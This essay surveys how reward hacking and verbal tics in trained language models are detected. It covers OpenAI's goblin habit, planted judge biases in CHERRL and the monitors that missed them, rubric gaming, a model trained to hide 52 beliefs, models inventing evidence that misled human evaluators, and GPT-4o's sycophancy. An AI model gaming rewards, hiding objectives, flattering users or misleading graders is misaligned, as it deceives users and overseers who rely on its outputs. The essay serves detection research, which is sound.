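In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* described an investigation that included most of these steps. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models had increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. The habit was easy to overlook because no evaluation score had collapsed, no training metric had spiked, and a single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless.

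After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to check its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find this especially alarming.

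The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo reports that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". A second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in answers to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference without any fault in training.

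OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of datasets or the size of the bonus, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring the creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favor the creatures about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI also doesn't report rescoring the same outputs with the creatures removed, so the reward may have favored playful writing in general, with goblins becoming more common because they often appeared in it.

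The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that prompt. OpenAI concludes that the style carried over from samples with the prompt to samples without it.

Using a policy's outputs for supervised fine-tuning could reinforce the habit further, because the next model learns the policy's verbal tics. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

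If the fine-tuning data already contain goblins, the next reference model will mention them too, and comparing the policy's word counts with that model's will understate the habit. A team should therefore also compare new policies with a reference model from an earlier generation.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. The company also removed the reward that favored them and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4, even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's employees noticed the mentions as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as beginning "Never talk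 about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", with an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request.

In the investigation, counts and reward comparisons helped explain the habit, but people had noticed it first. Ranking every word might have flagged "goblin" when GPT-5.1 launched, depending on the sample. If "goblin" had risen from 100 uses to 275 in samples of equal size, its z-score would be about 8.7, above the strict cutoff of 4.9. A 52% rise in "gremlin" from the same starting point would score 3.3, below the cutoff.

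### "Delve" and human feedback

Researchers have studied overused words most closely in scientific writing, where "delve" and "intricate" became far more common after chatbots arrived. According to Wu and colleagues, Kobak and others analyzed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated from the excess of such words that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Studies of published text can't easily show why models favor certain words. Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers several possible causes, including the text used for next-word prediction, the examples used for fine-tuning and the preferences of people who rate answers.

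In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to look for the effect of human feedback. The Base version had learned only to predict text, while the Instruct version had also learned from examples and from preferences between answers. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and collected more than 2 million words of continuations from each.

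| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |

The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the Base version did. It also used 813 of these more often than the scientists had in the second halves of the same abstracts. Earlier researchers had named 32 words that language models overuse, and 28 of them appeared on the list.

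Juzek and Ward ranked words by percentage increase, which favors rare words. Most of their top 20 appear in the Base version's text 0.6 times per million words, or about once in the whole sample. "Radar" ranks high because a few abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct version kept mentioning it. With Monroe and colleagues' formula and no prior, "underscore" would have a z-score of roughly 10 and "radar" roughly 4. A z-score of 4 would still pass an ordinary significance test, so a team also has to read examples to recognize a change of topic.

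The next experiment tested whether people prefer text that contains the overused words. A language model wrote many versions of the same abstracts, and the researchers chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the words and the other had few. They removed versions containing "delve" and other well-known giveaways. They recruited participants mainly from African countries because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless responses, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favored the version with more of the overused words.

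They report this preference as highly significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Their main test treats all choices as independent, even though each participant judged up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between texts. It gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Not all the words seemed to appeal to participants. When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time.

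Even if the preference is real, it is small. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1 points for the whole abstract. At a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of writing the word-heavy version by about 2.6. That is much less than the 80-fold rise in "nuanced", so human preferences could explain such a rise only if the penalty were much weaker or other parts of training contributed.

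Overused phrases may also come from training examples written by other models. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which compares human and generated texts, found that "testament to" was common mainly in models trained to follow instructions and rare or absent in base models. It suggests that such phrases pass from model to model when developers train one model on another's text. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't separate this effect from the effect of rewards, so a team needs to compare the chat model with the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning.

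*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examined the phrase "rather than" in ratings, reward models and checkpoints. The phrase was seven times as frequent in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. In two datasets of human preferences, responses containing it had 37% and 24% higher odds of being preferred, after accounting for length. The increase was 9% with GPT-4o as the rater, and there was none with GPT-4.

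The researchers also tested four reward models on sentences from real papers. On average, all four scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with a neutral clause of the same length. The two clauses differed in content, so the models may not have been rewarding the contrast itself. The four models also belong to one family.

This preference didn't make "rather than" more common in the one model whose training stages the researchers could compare. They had three checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write papers from the titles and abstracts of 2026 papers. The model used the phrase 0.44 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.22 times after preference training and 0.21 times after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each figure is based on fewer than 30 uses. Still, a phrase can score well with graders without becoming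 more common in a policy's answers, so a team has reason to measure both its effect on scores and its frequency.

### Comparing the models token by token

Word counts can mix up a change of style with a change of topic, as they did with "radar". Token-shift studies largely avoid this by giving both models the same preceding text. One model writes an answer, and the researchers check how highly the other model ranks the chosen token at each position. *Nudging* (2024) counts a position as changed if the base model ranks the aligned model's token below third.

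*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used this approach to compare base models with versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, with or without reinforcement learning. At most positions, both models ranked the same token first. The tokens that changed were mainly stylistic, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. Alignment had more effect near the start of an answer, which supports counting first sentences separately. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, changed the base model's token distribution much less than supervised fine-tuning did. Much of the change from fine-tuning concerned what to say and how to present it.

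Token comparisons can undercount the policy's overuse of a word, though, whereas word counts would include every mention. Once the policy has written the first part of "goblin", the reference model will probably predict the rest. After one "goblin" has appeared, the reference model may also give a second one a higher probability.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for the positions where two models disagree most. They gave each position $i$ the score

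$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\text{KL}_i}{H_{1,i}+H_{2,i}}$$

where $\text{KL}_i$ is the divergence between the models' next-token distributions and each $H$ measures how uncertain one model is. Dividing by the uncertainty favors positions where the models confidently disagree. The team then had each model continue the text 20 times from those positions and asked a language model to describe the differences.

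A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite found mostly differences in formatting. In response to an anniversary request, for example, one version always introduced its options with headings and the other always used bold text. Such habits are worth finding because many reward models favor formatting, but the comparison found no broader changes in behavior.

### Describing differences in words

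Word counts can miss exploits that have no fixed wording, such as flattering users, agreeing with their mistakes, or falsely claiming to meet a rubric. The count for one phrase may also fall when the habit behind it has only changed form. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol revise papers it had written. In papers based on 2026 titles, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, but the related pattern "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. Combined, the two patterns became slightly more common.

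Researchers have also built tools that describe such differences in sentences. The main method that Kempf and colleagues tested has these steps:

1. Collect both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts.
2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences and summarize each group in one sentence.
4. Have a judge check each sentence against answers to 500 new prompts.

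The language-model method was compared with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes such a toolkit. For the two versions of Gemini, both methods showed that the newer one used more tables. A text search confirmed this, finding tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's. The language-model method produced a description of tables being used to organize information, while the autoencoder method produced a description of the hyphens and vertical bars that form them.

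In another test, a model's average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68 after it was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The autoencoder method missed this change. Only the language-model method detected it, although measuring answer length would have revealed it too. These tools are therefore best used alongside simple counts.

A language model asked to find differences will usually report some, whether or not they are real. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a blind test. The system groups related prompts, shows a language model about 20 pairs of answers from each group, and asks for one sentence describing how the two models being compared differ. Another language model then scores how well new answers fit that description, without being told which model wrote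 them. The system keeps a description only if the scores separate the two models after a statistical correction for the number of descriptions tested.

The system was tested on two copies of a model, one of which had been secretly instructed to adopt a persona. In all four runs for each of 36 personas, at least one of the system's descriptions identified the persona. Requiring only one correct description is a generous standard, because each run produced up to 35. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the persona. An explicit instruction may also change a model's answers more than a small bias in a reward would.

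None of these descriptions shows that the reward caused the difference. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could make that connection because it studied training runs with a known reward. Agents in a game earned 0.02 points for each message they sent during certain phases, and the researchers used an autoencoder feature to discover that the agents were sending duplicates. When they read the outputs, they saw that the agents had also started writing duplicate diary entries. As with the goblins, a rewarded habit had apparently spread to a setting where it earned nothing. Comparing the rewards for diary entries alone would not have explained the duplicates.

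Word counts and descriptions can both miss a behavior if few prompts bring it out. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that its user was female, and neither method detected this. Only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and even on those the model showed it rarely and inconsistently. A team checking for side effects of a reward should therefore include prompts from the tasks where that reward applied, as well as ordinary prompts to see whether the behavior has spread.

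## Experiments that test whether reading high-scoring outputs finds known exploits

The training reports describe exploits that people found. They can't show how many others went unnoticed, or whether a careful reader could have caught the known ones sooner. To measure that, researchers need a training run with a known exploit, or a separate measure of answer quality.

### A judge with a planted bias

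In June 2026, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers bias the judge themselves. One language-model judge scores each output from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second judge adds 0.5 if it finds one particular feature, such as phrases built on the word "empower". The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trains on the total. The researchers log the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they know how much of the reward comes from the exploit.

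The experiments used GRPO on health questions and on instructions with specific requirements. Four biases were planted for each kind of task, one per run. They favored certain words, polite closings, a rigid three-part structure, and self-praise, which Rubicon's filter also targets.

Two numbers date the start of the hacking. The reward gap is the average total score minus the average rubric score. Every bonus is worth 0.5, so

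$$\text{gap} = 0.5 \times \text{share of outputs that earn the bonus}$$

and a gap of 0.10 means that one output in five has the feature. The other number is the share of high-scoring outputs, those with a total of at least 0.99, that show the shortcut. An output with the feature can enter this group with a rubric score of 0.49, while one without it needs a nearly perfect 0.99. The exploit should therefore be more common there than in the batch as a whole, as the theory of high scores predicts.

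The onset is the first step at which both the gap and the share pass their thresholds. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the team tried 12 combinations, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%, and used the step that came up most often. Six of the eight runs developed the hack. The table also shows how closely two automated detectors, described below, estimated each onset.

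| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) | Agent's estimate | Step-by-step monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite closings | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| Health | "Feel free" | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Instructions | "Empower" | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
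| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

By this definition, about 16% to 24% of all outputs already earn the bonus at the onset. If the share is 20%, ten random outputs have an 89% chance of including at least one with the feature. The feature is therefore already common by the onset. Someone reading the top-scoring outputs might have found it earlier, but the study doesn't compare that method with reading outputs at random.

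### Why the policy finds some biases sooner

The odds ratio in the table measures whether the feature tended to appear in good answers before any hacking began. If $B$ means that an output has the feature and $T$ means that its rubric score is above 0.5, the ratio over the first 60 steps is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid T))}{P(B\mid \text{not } T)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid \text{not } T))}$$

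If 10% of good answers and 17% of poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio of the good-answer rate to the poor-answer rate is about 0.59. Within each kind of task, exploits with higher ratios tended to start earlier. When polite closings happen to appear in good answers, training for quality makes them more common too, so the policy collects the bonus more often. Self-praise appeared disproportionately in poor answers, so the rubric score counteracted the bonus.

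Three runs per task is little evidence, and the feature's initial frequency probably matters too. In the two runs without a hack, the feature was rare for the task. One run used polite closings in responses to instructions, and the other used the three-part structure in answers about health. Under GRPO, a bonus can't affect training on a prompt if none of that prompt's rollouts earns it. The size of the bonus also matters, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for "feel free" from step 133 to step 70.

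Once a feature took hold, it could spread very fast. The share of high-scoring outputs with "feel free" rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. But the three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, probably because it was hard for the small model to produce. When the researchers asked the model for each feature, it produced the structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

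Benchmark scores did not consistently reveal the hack. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praise model trained on instructions scored 10.5 and its unbiased counterpart scored 8.5, so a team relying on that comparison would have picked the hacked model.

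### An agent that reads the training log

The CHERRL researchers also built an agent to find when reward hacking began, using the kind of log an ordinary team would have. The log contains the step number, prompt, output, total score and rubric, but not how the score divides into quality and bonus. The agent compares early outputs with late ones to identify a suspected exploit, then counts how often it appears at several checkpoints to narrow down when it spread. It also audits high-reward samples, and it ends without an alert if the evidence doesn't support any suspected exploit.

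The best version missed the onset by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The three-part structure accounted for 82 of those steps, but it spread so gradually that the agent's estimate still fell within the plausible range. The total error was 11 steps when measured against the plausible ranges. Each run cost about five cents to check.

Claude Code, a general coding agent, raised an alert in all six runs with each of the four models the team tried, but its total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. The simpler monitors did much worse. They read three outputs, including the model's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. They missed all three health runs, and showing them the scores didn't help. An offer to "feel free" to ask more looks normal at the end of a medical answer unless the reader notices that earlier answers rarely had it.

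Judging from the agent's logs, reading top-scoring outputs seems to help most when an exploit has no fixed wording. To find the "feel free" exploit, the agent sampled outputs from across the run, noticed the phrase and counted it. Word counts were less useful for self-praise, so the agent relied more on reading high-scoring outputs. In one logged attempt, it put the onset of self-praise at step 480, two steps late. But the researchers never tested the agent without the high-scoring outputs, so it is unknown how much those outputs helped.

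In an exploratory trial with an older model, the agent recognized the hack but dated it to step 631 instead of 116, because it mainly compared the first and last checkpoints and skipped the middle of the training run. The researchers advise human auditors to look for an early period when the habit is rare, a period when it rises sharply, and later outputs that still earn high rewards for it.

All six test runs contained a hack, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without one. The scoring also considered only the date, not the diagnosis. In the run that rewarded polite closings, the best version of the agent missed the date by only seven steps but described the problem as padding with "meta-commentary". In the "feel free" run, it cited the phrase as evidence but labeled the problem length inflation. A team that responded by penalizing length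 would have left the real bonus in place.

### Five readers and 120 outputs

Five of the study's authors also read 120 shuffled outputs from four runs, divided equally among the periods before, around and after the onset. Each author rated the planted shortcut in every output as absent, weak or dominant, without seeing the output's score or training step.

All five raters gave the same rating to 85 of the outputs, and at least three agreed on every output. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.897. Only one output received both "absent" and "dominant" ratings.

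This is good evidence that people can recognize these shortcuts consistently when given a definition. The authors had read a definition of each shortcut and practiced on examples, so the audit doesn't test whether they could have discovered one. The published results show how well the authors agreed with each other, but not whether their ratings rose at the estimated onset.

### A stronger judge as the measure of quality

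If researchers haven't planted a bias, they can't subtract the exploit's effect from the score. They can instead have a more accurate judge grade the same answers, much as Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered questions from a separate benchmark. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, both graded the answers. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. Sonnet's scores then fell from a peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's scores fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

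A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, which can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. A judge whose errors change as the policy changes could explain it, so Yang and colleagues also examined individual criteria and the outputs. At step 600, 41.5% of all medical criteria were accepted by the training judge but rejected by the stronger judge, and only 2.5% were the reverse. Late answers consisted largely of templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science question reached the length limit. Reading a few random outputs would have exposed a problem that severe. The two curves also show when the decline began, so a team can tell which checkpoints to read.

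To counter this, the team omits a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, using the same selection for all rollouts of a prompt. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing on steps that omit that criterion. With half the criteria omitted, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Omitting criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under ordinary training.

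Randomly omitting criteria works less well when several of them test for the same thing. If three such criteria are each omitted independently half the time, all three are omitted together only 12.5% of the time. Omitting them as a group raises this to 50%. Grouping similar criteria improved the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science. Nearly all these comparisons use one training run per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

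In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and checked its answers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

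The undeserved credits followed three patterns. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required support. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea in place of the specific claim. These proportions barely changed during training, so anyone checking high-scoring answers against a rubric can look for the same three faults throughout a run.

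The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers $o$, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi(o\mid \text{prompt}) - \log \pi(o\mid \text{prompt, rubric})}{\text{length of } o}$$

This number moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. With the weak judge, the training reward was still rising long after that. A team can use the measure to detect when the policy has stopped improving, but someone still has to read the answers to learn why.

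### Answers that meet the rubric and read worse

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Both teams used rubrics from a collection called RubricHub. One is for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. Its 16 criteria call for a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and two uses of each medical name for the condition. A parent who wanted only the age range wouldn't need most of this. The rubric also rewards brevity, but a policy can earn far more by adding material.

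Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained under the stronger judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

| Rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
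| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things that should appear in an answer, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content.

Disclaimers were an especially easy way to earn credit, because one stock sentence, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, can meet the criterion on almost any medical question. Referrals to therapy similarly scored well with the reward model for Anthropic's early assistants. Criteria asking for a disclaimer made up 8.4% of the weight. The original model met 25.6% of them and the trained model met 60.4%, the largest gain in any category, yet the panel rated the trained model's answers slightly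 less safe.

The 78.4% figure may overstate how much worse the answers became, because the judges without rubrics still had detailed instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Readers who value thoroughness might choose differently. The result was also weaker on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults. The trained model's overall rating there was only 0.24 points lower, and judges without rubrics preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts where both panels reached a majority.

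Still, the size of the reversal suggests reading high-scoring samples as a user would, before looking at the rubric. This gives the reader a better chance of noticing that an answer is bloated or wrong. A reader who starts with the rubric may tick off the same items as the judge and agree with the score.

### Fifty-two hidden beliefs about reward models

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a harder version of this problem, a 2025 auditing game in which Anthropic asked human researchers to discover a model's hidden objectives. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and further training had taught it to hide them. One belief was that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Another was that they penalize a certain kind of data type in the programming language Kotlin.

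Reading ordinary outputs is a poor way to find habits this narrow. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for Kotlin code, someone who reads 100 random answers has about a 10% chance of seeing any Kotlin. Recipes with chocolate are easier to come across, but they look odd only when the dish shouldn't contain chocolate. Sorting a whole batch by reward might not help either, because the beliefs about what reward models score highly were false, and a real reward model might give chocolate no bonus.

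*Diff Mining*, published in August 2026, found traces of the beliefs without relying on the model to disclose them. The method compares the scores that models assign to possible next tokens and ranks the tokens that stand out. The top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", and "AI" pointed to the subject all 52 beliefs had in common. The ranking shows an auditor which topics to examine, but not how the model behaves on them. The researchers could match "Kotlin" to a particular belief because they had the full list. An auditor without the list would still have to read the model's Kotlin code and work out what was unusual about it.

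### Readers who approved wrong answers

A reader can also read a faulty answer and approve it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 evaluators who judged answers about long passages and 10 students who judged Python programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could measure the readers' mistakes on outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

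| | Passages, reward model for this task | Passages, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Readers' error rate before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that readers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, so the rise in approval came mostly from the readers' mistakes. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the mistakes.

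On passages, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one case the trained version made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree. It also argued for wrong answers more consistently than the original, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, a switch that readers easily caught.

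Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way. This is a more serious limit on reading than the ones in CHERRL, where the planted habits were visible on the surface. Sorting by reward may make the problem worse, because if the features that raise the grader's score also persuade the reader, the top of the list will contain the most persuasive wrong answers.

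Later work has cast doubt on how far the passage results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. The policy saw only the beginning of each passage, which by GPT-4o's assessment was too little to determine the answer in more than 86% of cases. In those cases, the policy could do little except guess and argue persuasively.

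A follow-up to the experiment with the general reward model showed both models the full passage and used a newer policy model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. With the passages shortened again and the other changes kept, accuracy was close to chance, but the hacking didn't return. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. The follow-up didn't repeat the test with human readers.

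The original team replied that they deliberately withheld the passage because real evaluators often lack time to check a long source. That fairly describes much human labeling, but the original paper didn't mention this choice. Because the passage was withheld, the experiment tests training with a badly informed grader, not reinforcement learning from human feedback in general.

The programming result has held up somewhat better, although nobody has repeated it with corrections. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. The reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem, chosen to imitate the few simple tests that students wrote in a pilot study, so the grader and the students were likely to miss the same errors. After training, wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote, while the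 original model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. The new programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied even more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Checking high-reward code like this requires running it on harder inputs than the grader used, because reading it and trying a few easy cases can miss the same errors the grader missed.

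## Released models whose user tests and win rates looked good

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after the new version did well in the company's evaluations and a user test. Complaints about its flattery began almost immediately, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The user test had not shown why people liked the answers.

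### GPT-4o's flattery

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings sometimes favored agreeable answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

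The user test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. It could hardly have exposed a policy that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings by flattering people, because such a policy would earn more of them in the test too.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. By the company's account, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI's launch process also had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed their unease. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from users, and it launched the update.

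Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, and their account is somewhat different. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy, apparently before the launch. If so, some testers had already identified the problem. The two accounts may still be compatible, since a discussion among colleagues isn't necessarily a formal objection to a launch.

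The testers talked with a finished candidate model, so they could tell only that something about it had changed. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone sorted training rollouts by the new reward and read the top ones. Doing so might have shown that flattery was concentrated in the highest-scoring rollouts, which would have pointed to the reward responsible.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

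That earlier version, from late March, may have had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. A test that compares each candidate with the current model can miss a gradual change like this. If several updates each add a little flattery, users may prefer each one to the one before, and no single test shows the total increase.

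OpenAI then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let users who want to give feedback try some updates before launch. The new rules would have given the testers' unease more weight in April. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is unclear how many good updates the rules would delay.

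### Training and testing on heart emojis

OpenAI published no figures from its user test, but Meta did for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with the Love reward weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

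The version trained with a Love reward weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more Love reactions than the version trained without that reward, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell as the weight rose, and both versions scored lower on safety. When the team read the answers, the most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Han and colleagues also warn that over-optimizing the Love reward can lead a model to end its answers repeatedly with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

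Users react with a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. At that rate, a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The reaction rate is very little evidence of what people thought of the other 99.9%.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions measured in user tests, which gave the team good reason to trust it at first. But Meta had not trained those versions directly to earn Love reactions. When a policy learns to ask for affection, its reward-model score and its Love reactions in user tests can both rise, which would look like success. Han and colleagues advise against using the reward model alone to approve a release, because it mainly captures positive tone. They recommend separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and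 safety.

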